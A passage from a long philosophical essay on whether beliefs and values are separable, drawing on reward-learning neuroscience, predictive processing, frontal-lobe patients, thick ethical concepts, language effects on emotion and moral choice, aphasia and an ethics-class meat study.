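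Dudhabhate and Costa think such findings may lead the field to greatly improve the standard theory of dopamine or abandon it. The findings fit Taylor's first premise, because the brain apparently does not have separate teaching signals for values and beliefs. But a shared teaching signal doesn't make values and beliefs inseparable, and neither do tangled connections.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

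Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested in twelve rats whether a learned value can change before the animal has any new experience of the reward. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar solution, and a third lever signaled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

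One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the body react as if it were dangerously short of sodium, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the levers appeared again, but no solution followed. The first time the salt lever came out that day, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they went on ignoring the third lever.

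The rats did not taste the strong salt solution again until after this test. This time they reacted mostly with the tongue and paw movements that rats make for pleasant tastes. That night they had free access to a weaker salt solution and drank about 21 ml, compared with under 3 ml normally. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

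A stored value cannot explain the rats' first approach, because all their experience of the salt lever had been bad. A model-free learner would have kept avoiding the lever until it tasted salt again and found it good. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered the taste the lever predicted, and that their brains recalculated its appeal from this memory and their bodily state.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simple way for a brain to do this. It learns a separate estimate $V_i$ for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt, and adds the estimates up using weights $m_i$ that depend on current needs:

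$$V = \sum_i m_i V_i$$

Suppose the salt lever predicts one unit of salt and the sugar lever one unit of sugar. The weight for salt is negative when the animal has plenty of sodium and positive when it has too little. With made-up weights, the model gives these values:

| | Weight on salt | Weight on sugar | Value of salt lever | Value of sugar lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sodium | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
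| Short of sodium | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The value of the salt lever reverses without any change in what the rat has learned. In this model, each $V_i$ is close to a belief about how much salt or sugar is coming, and each weight is close to a desire. So the model separates a learned value into the two parts that the café estimate combined.

There is little direct evidence for the model. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine cells from a single monkey and found that some responded most to pictures that predicted banana and others to pictures that predicted juice. There is better evidence that dopamine signals follow bodily need. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, rats' dopamine cells became less active than usual when the animals tasted salt in their normal state. After the rats lost sodium, the cells responded to salt even more strongly than they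 had to sugar. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that when rats had eaten their fill, a cue for food triggered less dopamine release, even before the rats could learn that the food was now less rewarding.

Rats do not always recompute values like this. Robinson and Berridge point out that in some earlier experiments, rats that had learned to obtain salt by their own actions did not try harder to get it when they became short of sodium until they had tasted it in that state. A brain seems able to hold both stored and computed values, and which one guides behaviour seems to depend on the situation.

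The salt experiment is good evidence that an animal's wants can reverse while its expectations stay the same, as we would expect if claim 1 is true. It doesn't test claim 2, because the change came from the rats' bodies and not from learning a fact. It also isn't obvious that a basic desire changed. We could say that the rats stopped disliking salt and started wanting it, or that they had wanted the right amount of sodium all along. The example of lemonade in hot weather can be described in the same two ways. The desire that led the rats to gnaw the lever is also closer to a craving than to a value, since rats presumably don't stand by what they want.

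### Are desires a kind of prediction?

Some neuroscientists and philosophers deny that the brain needs both beliefs and desires. According to predictive processing, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark have done much to develop, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors in these predictions. It can do this by revising a prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. To pick up a mug, for example, the brain predicts the feeling of a hand around the mug, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is correct.

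In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press quote Friston, Clark and a colleague as saying that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever for food because it predicts that it will not be hungry. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), Clark describes desires as webs of prior "beliefs" and holds that a single construct plays the roles of both belief and desire. This construct is much like a besire, except that it would cover everything a person wants and not only moral judgements. If Clark is right, claim 1 is false.

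The best-known objection is the dark room problem. If the brain only works to reduce prediction errors, people would find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise them. The usual reply is that people have built-in predictions they do not easily give up, such as that they will have a full stomach. On this view, someone who stays in the room gets hungry, the prediction fails, and the only way to correct the error is to go out and eat.

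The philosopher Colin Klein argued that this reply faces a dilemma. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, explains it with the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If a thirsty woman could revise this prediction based on evidence, then a long wait without water should lead her to conclude that she is not someone who drinks when thirsty. So the prediction has to resist revision if it is to make her act. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she should revise the prediction at once, so it would have to be both unrevisable and revisable.

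She could hold a more complicated prediction, that she drinks when thirsty unless the water is contaminated. But she would also need exceptions for water that belongs to someone else, water she is saving for tomorrow, and many other cases. A Humean can explain her behavior much more easily by saying that she believes the water is contaminated and so no longer wants to drink it.

Defenders of the theory can answer that the brain changes how much weight it gives to a prediction compared with the evidence against it. A prediction produces action if it has enough weight, and is otherwise revised to fit the evidence. Yon and colleagues object that giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence, so a prediction acting as a desire can't also track the facts. But people pursue goals and track the facts at the same time. A man reaching for a mug can notice that someone has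 nudged it and correct his movement midway, which requires him to register where his hand is as well as where he wants it to be. Junker and colleagues add that something has to set the weights to suit the person's needs, and that explaining this by what the person wants would reintroduce desire.

Klein's dilemma seems to me­et with no good answer as long as the theory has only one kind of state. Junker and colleagues argue that newer versions escape it because they have two. In these versions, which date from a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, the agent compares possible plans and tends to choose the one with the lowest expected free energy:

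$$\text{expected free energy} = \text{expected ambiguity} + \text{risk}$$

Ambiguity is roughly how much uncertainty the plan would leave, and risk is how far its likely results are from the outcomes the agent prefers. The models store these preferences separately from what the agent has learned about its surroundings, although Friston and colleagues make them sound like beliefs by describing preferred outcomes as ones the agent expects to bring about. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red and explores an all-blue world. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. They conclude that its preference is effectively a desire, though it isn't called one.

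This works only if the agent's preferences don't follow its observations. One group of researchers has proposed that agents learn preferences the way they learn facts, by keeping count of what happens. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he likes spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of his life. In the researchers' own simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal began to seek out the obstacles. A person can be served the same dish every night at school and hate it, so at least some preferences must come from something other than counting.

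Junker and colleagues report that Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer made a similar case in 2022. The three matched terms in the mathematics of expected free energy to the ordinary idea of desire, and argued that an organism can have desires even if the theory describes it correctly.

Some of Friston's followers hold that any system that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it were reducing prediction errors, and infer that goals and desires don't really exist. But if the description fits every such system, it does little to constrain what happens inside one. Similarly, the second description of the walker fits all her choices without showing what is in her head. Junker and colleagues have shown that predictive processing can include desires separate from beliefs, and that it works better when it does. Experiments would have to determine whether human brains separate beliefs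 and desires as neatly as these models do.

### Judgement without motivation

If an injury removed a person's desires but left her beliefs intact, the two could hardly be a single state. The most discussed cases involve damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, low and near the midline. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the nineteenth-century patient Phineas Gage among these cases and uses the condition's common name, "acquired sociopathy".

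In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies used these patients to argue that moral beliefs do not necessarily motivate people to act. The patients reason normally about moral questions and give the same answers as other people, but often do not act accordingly. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), she proposes that people need the region to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. On her account, damage early in life prevents a person from learning these concepts, while damage in adulthood stops moral thinking from setting off emotion and motivation as it normally would. Roskies compares this to damage to the hippocampus, after which patients can't form new memories of facts and events but still have their old ones.

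If she is right, moral judgements are not besires, and claim 1 is true of them. But her explanation is less helpful to claim 2. In a healthy brain, the route is intact and moral thinking regularly produces motivation, so on her account a change in moral judgement can cause a change in motivation.

Michael Cholbi objects that the patients may not have moral beliefs. Someone can reason that if enslaving people is wrong then selling them is wrong, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies replies that a person who accepted only such conditional statements could not answer the question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?", and the patients answer it as others do. Cholbi also argues that people who believe something usually act on it, and the patients don't. Roskies replies that if failing to act always showed a lack of belief, nobody could act against their own judgement.

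His most original objection is that the patients are bad at working out what other people believe, and so may be wrong about their own beliefs too. Roskies doubts that people need to be good at working out others' beliefs to know their own. Fermat could tell that he believed his last theorem, though he would have had no grounds for thinking that anyone else did.

Her replies to Cholbi are convincing, but they show only that the patients have some moral beliefs, not that their moral judgement is unharmed. *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) found that patients with this damage judge attempts to harm others abnormally. Stephanie Leary argues in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) that the patients make weaker judgements than other people about what they ought to do. Weaker judgements would motivate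 them less, so they would act on their desires for larger and quicker rewards instead. If so, their judgement and motivation have declined together, and the patients are not evidence against besires.

*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) measured motivation in 25 patients with damage to that region, a large number for so rare an injury. It compared them with 15 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. On each turn, a participant could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle, at 30 to 70% of full strength, for two to ten credits. The credits went to the participant on half the turns and to a stranger on the other half. The patients with ventromedial damage earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did, but roughly a quarter less for the stranger.

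Since the patients still did some work for the stranger, the result fits the weakened motivation Leary describes better than a complete loss of motivation. But the researchers did not ask them whether they ought to help, so the study can't show whether their judgement had weakened too. It does show that one motive can weaken while another remains. Damage nearer the region's outer side went with relatively more help for the stranger, which suggests that earlier researchers treated the region too simply.

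Some people have the opposite problem, a motivation without the belief that would make sense of it. Yon and colleagues mention people with drug addictions who feel driven to take a drug they expect no pleasure from, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases are hard to explain if wanting something is just predicting it, though they are evidence about urges rather than values.

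Philosophers also cite depression. Suppose a severely depressed man says his daughter's school play matters more than anything else that week, but he can't bring himself to get out of bed for it. If he means what he says, his motivation no longer matches his judgement. Like the nurse who was too exhausted to care, he has no injury that might have damaged his understanding. Lockwood and colleagues note that loss of motivation is common in many psychiatric and neurological disorders, so there should be plenty of cases to study.

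But depression often changes what people believe. The man may have come to think that nothing he does makes any difference, or that his daughter would enjoy the evening more without him, and those beliefs would explain why he stays at home. He may also want to go as much as ever but find that getting up takes far more effort than it used to. Feeling guilty as he lies there would suggest that he still wants to go, because people don't usually suffer over missing something they have stopped caring about.

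We could learn more by bringing him a recording of the play. If he watches it eagerly, he had kept the desire and the effort was what stopped him. If he still doesn't want to watch it but sincerely says that it matters, he is a much better example of judgement without motivation. A defender of besires could still say that the man is only remembering what he used to think.

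## What concepts and language do to values

Philosophers call "wrong" a thin concept because it condemns an act without describing it. Thick concepts such as "cruel", "rude" and "brave" seem to describe and evaluate at once. Calling a remark cruel, for example, condemns it but also gives some idea of what it was like. If the description and the evaluation can't be separated, judging a remark cruel may be neither purely a belief nor purely a desire, and claim 1 would be in doubt for much of what people care about.

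### Taking "cruel" apart

The simplest way to divide "cruel" into a description and an evaluation is to define it as "causes deep suffering, and is bad for that reason". Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, quote two counterexamples from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to stop them from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain.

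John McDowell argued that "cruel" cannot be split into a description plus condemnation, however much the description is improved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out his reasoning. If the split were possible, the description alone would settle which acts are cruel. An outsider who knew the description could then predict which new acts people would call cruel, without any idea of why they condemn them. McDowell thinks no outsider could do this.

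Suppose a visitor notices that villagers use the same word for beating a child, starving a dog and pulling the wings off flies. Then a schoolteacher reads a pupil's love letter aloud to the class. The visitor may expect the villagers to use the word again if she has begun to understand why they object to the earlier acts, but not if she has noticed only that those acts harm bodies.

McDowell thinks the visitor must at least try to make sense of the villagers' attitude before she can apply their word for a value, but she need not share that attitude. This makes his argument a weaker objection to claim 1 than it would be if she had to share the attitude, because her understanding of what the villagers condemn is a belief about them.

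Bernard Williams, who introduced the terms "thick" and "thin", accepted McDowell's argument and further concluded that "reflection can destroy knowledge". He imagined a society that never questions its practices and has only thick concepts. Its members may know that certain acts are lewd. If they start to ask whether their practices are good, they may give up the concept of lewdness and then no longer know which acts are lewd. But people can also keep a concept and stop endorsing it. A woman who has left a strict religious community can probably still tell which dresses her aunt would call immodest.

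### Putting the evaluation inside the description

Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can apply "cruel" without making or understanding evaluations, but they think the concept can still be divided into a description and a thin evaluation. The description can be incomplete, and the evaluation can complete it. On their account, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good because of some feature of how it shares things out, without specifying the feature. Someone who thinks equal shares make a distribution good and someone who thinks shares should match merit therefore have the same concept of justice but disagree about what is good.

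In Elstein and Hurka's account, the description of a virtue or vice contains a second evaluation. Courage involves accepting harm for the sake of a good that outweighs it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than their lives, while someone who dies refusing to give a robber a nickel is only foolhardy. Cruelty involves causing something bad because one wants it or doesn't care about it. The surgeons were not cruel, because they neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it. The debaucher was cruel if wasting a great talent is bad.

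Sometimes the evaluation is a matter of degree. Suppose a mother gives her own child's happiness 20 times as much weight as a stranger's. Someone who thinks a parent should give it 10 times as much weight will call her nepotistic, but someone who thinks 30 times is appropriate will not. They can agree about everything the mother does and about what nepotism is in general, and still disagree about how much weight a parent should give, a number that works much like a utility.

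A defender of McDowell can reply that people may have to recognise cruelty first to know which harms are bad in the relevant way. Elstein and Hurka agree that a thick judgement can be evidence for a thin one, but think the thin one explains the thick one. Greek civilisation's value explains why defending it was courageous, and the civilisation would have been worth supporting in peacetime too. The same seems true of cruelty. If it is bad for a talent to be wasted, it is also bad when the cause is an illness and nobody has been cruel.

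Pekka Väyrynen goes further and doubts that the overall evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning. He thinks speakers usually take it for granted instead. People who object to the word "chaste" because they see nothing good in sexual restraint avoid saying "Isolde is chaste". They also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", though neither sentence asserts that she is. So using the word seems to convey approval whatever the sentence asserts. Speakers can also use a thick word without its usual evaluation, as when someone complains that a carnival wasn't lewd and hopes that it will be next year. But "That was cruel and not bad in any way for it" sounds like a contradiction, which is easier to explain if the evaluation is part of the meaning.

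Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that evaluative words are hard to capture in neutral terms for general reasons that have nothing to do with evaluation. For example, what counts as heavy is different for a suitcase and a laptop, and it would be hard to write a rule for every case, but nobody concludes that "heavy" is partly a desire. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that McDowell assumes too much about his opponents, who think that moral judgements express attitudes. Blomberg argues that they have several ways to account for thick concepts.

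Suppose the student who gave up meat and a pig farmer look at a sow in a crate too narrow to turn round in. They agree on the size of the crate, the sow's health and the farmer's reasons for using the crate, but only the student calls it cruel. On Elstein and Hurka's account, they may disagree about whether confinement is bad for a pig that is not in pain, or about whether the farmer cares enough. McDowell would say that if the student is right, the farmer is failing to see something about the crate. We could test these accounts by asking the farmer which other practices she would call cruel. He would probably do well, because farmers who have argued with campaigners know what they object to. This would fit McDowell's argument, since the farmer would have made sense of her attitude, and Elstein and Hurka's, since he would have learned what she thinks is bad for pigs. But if he can predict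 her judgements without sharing her concern, knowing how to use the word does not require having the value.

Elstein and Hurka have the stronger argument about meaning. That doesn't settle how people think, because a word's definition can have two parts even if nobody who uses the word thinks of them separately. The student may simply see the crate as cruel. If so, what she sees on a farm depends partly on what she cares about, and it is hard for her to list the plain facts first and evaluate them afterwards.

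### Dividing up possibilities

People's values may also affect how they divide up a choice before they evaluate the options. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she eats meat and dairy together. But she still counts days from sunset, and when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might have eaten something else. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her religious life, and that those values survive in the way she divides up her options.

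Such a division can change a choice even when beliefs and values stay the same. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. Birds fly into windows less often if the glass has a visible coating. Hamza knows this but compares windows only by whether they have one pane or two. Suppose the shop stocks equal numbers of four kinds of window, which would kill the following numbers of birds each year (the figures are made up):

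| | Coated | Uncoated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pane | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Two panes | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| **Average** | **1** | **10** | |

If Hamza asks "one pane or two?", he will choose two and can expect 5 deaths a year. If he asks "coated or uncoated?", he will choose coated and can expect 1 death a year. So to predict his choice, we need to know how he divides up the options as well as what he believes and wants.

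A defender of clean separation can reply that a sensible planner chooses its divisions to serve its values. Suppose $U(\pi_c)$ is how well things can be expected to go if an agent follows its best plan $\pi_c$ under the division $c$, and $C(c)$ is the cost of planning that way. The best division is the one with the highest

$$U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

Aronowitz illustrates this with three robots in a hedge maze. The robot that only has to find its way out can use a flat map, the one that trims the hedges needs a map that shows their height, and the one that clears the paths needs a map that shows how heavy the obstacles are. An observer could guess each robot's goal from its map, but only because the designer chose the map to suit the goal.

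Habit, memory and language also affect how people divide up experience. In a 2018 study by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, speakers of French and German watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction. French speakers tend to use a new verb at that point ("comes in and goes up the stairs"), while German speakers can use one verb for both movements ("comes in and up the stairs"). This difference in language explains the result more plausibly than French speakers caring more about changes of direction. Aronowitz adds that reorganising one's memories every time one's values changed would take a lot of effort, so it is reasonable for old divisions to persist.

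This shows that people's divisions do not simply follow from their present values. But the divisions may not be values themselves. If a value is something a person is prepared to stand by, Masha's question about lunch doesn't express one, because she would disown the rule behind it. It may be a habit, like reaching for a light switch where it was in one's old house. One could test this by giving her a meal planner that never mentions meat or dairy. If she felt something was missing, that would be some evidence that she still cared.

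Aronowitz thinks that such divisions can also give a person a reason to change. Zaid, who doesn't care about birds, picks up his brother's habit of sorting things by how they affect birds. On her view, he now has some reason to care about them, because it is better for a person's values to be coherent. But by the same reasoning, a man who picked up a gambler's habit of sorting his evenings by the odds would have some reason to gamble. More plausibly, the habit makes Zaid notice birds, and noticing them may lead him to care. A way of describing the world would then have caused his values to change.

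### Putting a feeling into words

Charles Taylor believes that the connection between language and feelings is closer than cause and effect. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor (1971) rejects the simple view that words for feelings only describe feelings that were already there. People who learn a richer vocabulary for emotions often seem to have a richer emotional life, and not just better descriptions of the old one. A novel may introduce a reader to an emotion he had not been aware of, and there is no clear line between becoming able to identify it and becoming able to feel it.

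Charles Taylor also rejects the other account, on which a feeling is whatever a person says it is. He argues that people can't make themselves accept just any description, and that others can rightly tell them that a description they have accepted is self-deceiving. He concludes that how a person interprets a feeling is part of what the feeling is. Shame, for instance, involves seeing a situation as shameful and wanting to hide. Hiding out of shame differs from hiding from an armed pursuer, and nobody could explain the difference without mentioning shame again.

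In *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it*, Carrigan (2024) quotes an example from Charles Taylor's later book *Cosmic Connections*. A man is angry at what someone did and takes his anger for moral indignation. Then he realises he was really bothered because the other person's action made his own inaction look bad. The realisation changes his anger itself, because he is now appalled at himself as well.

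The change can also go the other way, from a discreditable feeling to a moral one. Suppose a laboratory technician loses a promotion to a colleague. She feels sour whenever she passes his new office, and she tells herself she is envious. Then a friend points out that the laboratory has promoted four men in a row over women with more experience. The technician starts to describe her feeling as a sense of injustice.

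When the name changes, what the feeling is about and what she does about it may change too. Envy is about what the colleague has and would probably fade if he lost the job or she got a better one, but a sense of injustice is about how the laboratory treats people, which a better job for her would not put right. Envy might lead her to avoid him, while a sense of injustice might lead her to ask other women about their experience and make a complaint. She may also stop being ashamed of the feeling and be prepared to stand by it, making it part of something she values and not just a mood.

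The words could be doing any of three things here:

| What the words do | What happened to the technician | What we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Report a value | She already resented unfairness and now has the right name for it | Signs of the value before the conversation, such as anger when another woman lost out |
| Cause a value to change | The new name made her look for unfairness, and what she found made her care about it | The value outlasts the conversation and could survive without the words |
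| Partly constitute a value | Seeing the promotion as unfair is part of what she feels | Without that way of seeing it, she has only a sour feeling that could equally be envy |

Colombetti (2009), in *What language does to feelings*, draws similar distinctions. Language can describe feelings, constitute them, clarify them, strengthen them or bring about new ones.

The technician could also be wrong. She may have accepted the name "injustice" because it is more flattering than "envy." If she got the next promotion under the same unfair system and her anger disappeared, we could reasonably conclude that she had been envious. So the new name can fail to match what she feels, as Charles Taylor accepts.

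Suppose a woman comes to see her unpleasant feeling about a laboratory as a sense of injustice. A Humean can describe her new state without Charles Taylor's theory, as the unpleasant feeling, a belief that the laboratory is unfair, and a desire for it to be fair. The combination counts as a sense of injustice only if she has the belief, just as a man counts as a widower only if his wife has died, but the belief and the desire could still be separate states. Taylor would presumably reply that the feeling itself is different once she sees it as a response to injustice. This is plausible as a description of experience but hard to test, because nobody can compare the feeling with and without the interpretation while keeping everything else the same.

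Some psychologists defend a similar view of emotions in general. They think a pounding heart and sweaty palms become fear only when a person uses the concept of fear to make sense of them. Brain regions that process the meanings of words are active when people feel emotions, which fits this view. But those regions could also be active because people are describing a feeling they already have.

### Defending an answer one did not give

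If people's moral statements simply reported their values, people should notice when someone swaps a statement for its opposite. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested this with a paper survey that swapped statements for their opposites. It asked 160 volunteers to rate how far they agreed with 12 statements, some about general moral principles and others about issues in the news. One statement was that large-scale government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden as a way of fighting crime and terrorism.

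The survey was on a clipboard, and the researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper with the original statements over another set. When a volunteer turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the set underneath. The volunteer's ratings stayed the same, but two of the statements beside them now meant the opposite. For instance, "forbidden" had become "permitted". The researchers then asked the volunteers to read out some of the statements and explain their ratings.

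Sixty-nine percent of the volunteers accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view. Scientific American reports that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position on at least one statement. Hall says this shows "how open and flexible people can actually be", and doesn't think it exposed anyone as a fool.

The result is good evidence that people's moral statements do not always report a settled opinion, but weaker evidence that they have no settled values. Someone who cares about both privacy and safety can sincerely argue against surveillance to protect privacy and for it to protect safety. The survey may have changed which value volunteers were thinking of without changing either value. Some volunteers may also have misread the new statement, or noticed that something was wrong and been too polite to mention it.

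It matters more whether people keep the view they have been led to defend. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), the same group tried a similar trick during a Swedish election campaign. They altered people's answers on issues that divided the left- and right-wing coalitions to place each person in the opposite camp. People noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% of them accepted the resulting overall score. Afterwards, up to 48% were willing to consider switching coalition, though that is a much smaller step than switching.

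Strandberg and colleagues (2018) followed people for longer in *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes*. They secretly reversed some of the political opinions that 140 people had given. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. The participants corrected about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again a week later, both groups had moved towards the false answers, and those who had given arguments moved considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results.

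The difference between the two groups is the best evidence here that language can cause attitudes to change. Both groups saw false answers, but putting a case for those answers into words had an extra effect. The participants learned nothing new about politics and were only misinformed about themselves, so the shift is hard to explain as the ordinary effect of information. However, a rating on a political issue is not a basic value. Someone who moves from opposing a tax to supporting it may care about the same things as before and have thought of a new way the tax would serve them. None of these experiments tested whether a person would reverse a commitment that had guided her for years, such as the student's refusal to eat pork.

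### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

Another way to isolate the effect of language is to ask the same question in different languages. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), the psychologist Albert Costa and colleagues used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man in front of it. In an experiment with 725 people, 18% of those who read the dilemma in their native language said they would push him, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. In a milder version, in which they could save the five by switching the trolley to a track where it would kill one person, about 80% said they would do so in either language.

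If the foreign language had only confused people, their answers to the milder version might have changed too. Costa and colleagues suggested that a foreign language arouses less emotion, so people feel less horror at the idea of pushing someone. Hayakawa and colleagues (2017) supported this explanation in *Thinking More or Feeling Less?*, using sets of dilemmas that separate concern about consequences from reluctance to break moral rules. A foreign language seemed to weaken the reluctance, and there was no sign that people were thinking more carefully about consequences.

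Meta-analyses by Circi and colleagues (2021) and by Del Maschio and colleagues (2022) found a modest overall effect on decisions, but results vary a lot between individual studies. Dylman and Champoux-Larsson (2020), for instance, did not find the effect in Swedes who answered in English, which most Swedes hear every day. This fits the emotional explanation, because a language people use all the time is likely to evoke more feeling than one they learned only in a classroom.

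A Spanish student probably has the same two concerns in both Spanish and English, for saving lives and for not killing, and English probably makes one of them less vivid. It would be strange if she valued human life differently for the ten minutes in which she reads English. Hume thought the Athenians might have voted differently if they could have pictured the burning ships, and a native language may make a concern more vivid, as that picture would have. The effect is also some evidence against particular words being part of a value, since the student can recognise both concerns in either language. At most, the value would include a concept that both languages can express.

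### Losing language, or never having it

Severe aphasia offers a way to test whether values depend on words from moment to moment, because if they do, people who lose their language should lose their values too. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews research on people with this condition. Some are almost unable to speak or understand sentences after damage to the left side of the brain, often from a stroke. Yet some can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, and work out what another person is thinking. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond to language are largely inactive during tasks like these, which also suggests that the tasks don't depend on language.

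Most of these tests measure reasoning rather than values. But someone solving a problem is pursuing a goal, and being able to work out what other people think is important for caring about them. So the evidence makes it unlikely that people have to talk to themselves to value anything. If the technician lost her words to a stroke, there is no reason to think she would stop minding about the promotions.

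Her sense of injustice may still have depended on language. She needed her friend's remark to see the pattern, and she learned what fairness is partly by talking. People with aphasia usually had decades of conversation before they lost their language. What they retain shows that a value can outlast the words that helped form it, as we would expect if those words were a cause of the value.

Studies of infants can test whether people have values before they learn to talk. In an experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down. Offered the helper and the pusher, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. This looked like a moral preference. But when 37 laboratories repeated the experiment, about 49% of 567 babies chose the helper, which is no better than chance. The babies may have had no preference,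 or the repeat experiment may have failed to detect one because it used films.

The evidence from animals is less ambiguous but concerns something simpler. Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) found that rats learned to open a small door to free a trapped cagemate, even when they could have eaten chocolate first. The rats that gnawed the salt lever also wanted something without having a word for it. So desires, and perhaps some kind of concern for others, do not need language. Whether these count as values depends on whether an animal can endorse what it wants, and a rat probably can't object on principle to how other rats are treated.

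### Millidge's proposal

In *The computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Beren Millidge, who also worked on the reward-bases model, argues that what people usually call their values, such as justice, freedom or loyalty, are mainly linguistic concepts. In his account, the brain learns these concepts largely by absorbing how other people talk, and each concept has positive or negative associations that spread to related ones. For example, a child might hear adults say "cheating" in an angry voice long before anyone cheats her. When she later learns that copying homework counts as cheating, copying begins to seem bad too.

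This would explain some facts that are hard to explain by reward alone. People care about things they have never experienced, such as elections in countries they will never visit. People who grow up in different cultures also have different values, although they have much the same needs for food, warmth and company. If Millidge is right, his view supports Jessica Taylor's premise that people form the values they act on partly through language.

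But learning a concept from other people's talk is not enough to make someone care about it. The farmer knows how campaigners use "cruel" and doesn't share their concern. The patients with frontal damage often fail to act on their moral judgements. Something other than language has to make the child mind about cheating, perhaps her wish for the adults' approval. Millidge's proposal therefore explains where the content of people's values comes from more convincingly than why those values motivate them. Since people with aphasia seem to keep their goals, the proposal is best understood as an account of how values form, not of what people need in order to have them.

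### How much each role explains

Of the roles language might play in values, the experiments best support a causal one. Giving arguments for an opinion made people more likely to hold it a week later, and changing the language of a dilemma changed what people said they would do. Neither effect requires new facts about the matter in question, so both count against the idea that only information about the world can change what people favour. However, the experiments involved opinions and hypothetical choices, so they do not by themselves show that language changes basic values. Children must learn some of their values through talk, but that is evidence about how people acquire values, not about whether an adult would give them up.

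People also often use language to report their values. When the student says that she hates cruelty and then spends more on food to avoid it, her statement is probably true. The survey experiments show that people's reports of particular opinions are unreliable, especially when things they already care about could support either side.

The case for the constitutive role rests mostly on argument. It is strong for values whose content requires a complicated concept, because nobody can object to a laboratory's promotions as unfair without some idea of fairness. But a person can have that idea without having a word for it, or without caring about fairness. A Humean can accept that the technician's value includes a concept, since a desire has to be for something, and still think her desire is a different kind of state from her belief about the laboratory.

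One could test the stronger claim, that words themselves are part of such values, on people who have lost their words to severe aphasia. An experimenter could let a player divide ten coins between himself and someone with aphasia, who can accept the division or push all the coins away so that neither gets any. If she rejects one coin when the player keeps nine, but accepts one coin when a machine makes the same division at random, she probably still cares about how people treat her. To find out whether she also cares about fairness to others, the experimenter could let her give up some of her own coins to correct an unfair division between two strangers.

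## What happens to people's values when they reflect

More than a thousand students in California read an argument against eating meat and discussed it in class. Researchers then checked what some of them bought for lunch and found that, on average, they bought less meat. It is much harder to tell whether the students had come to care about something new, and nearly all research on how thinking changes values has the same problem.

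### An argument against eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses into two groups. One group read ten pages by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed the article with a teaching assistant for fifty minutes and could also watch a short film. The other group did the same with an article by Singer about giving to charity.

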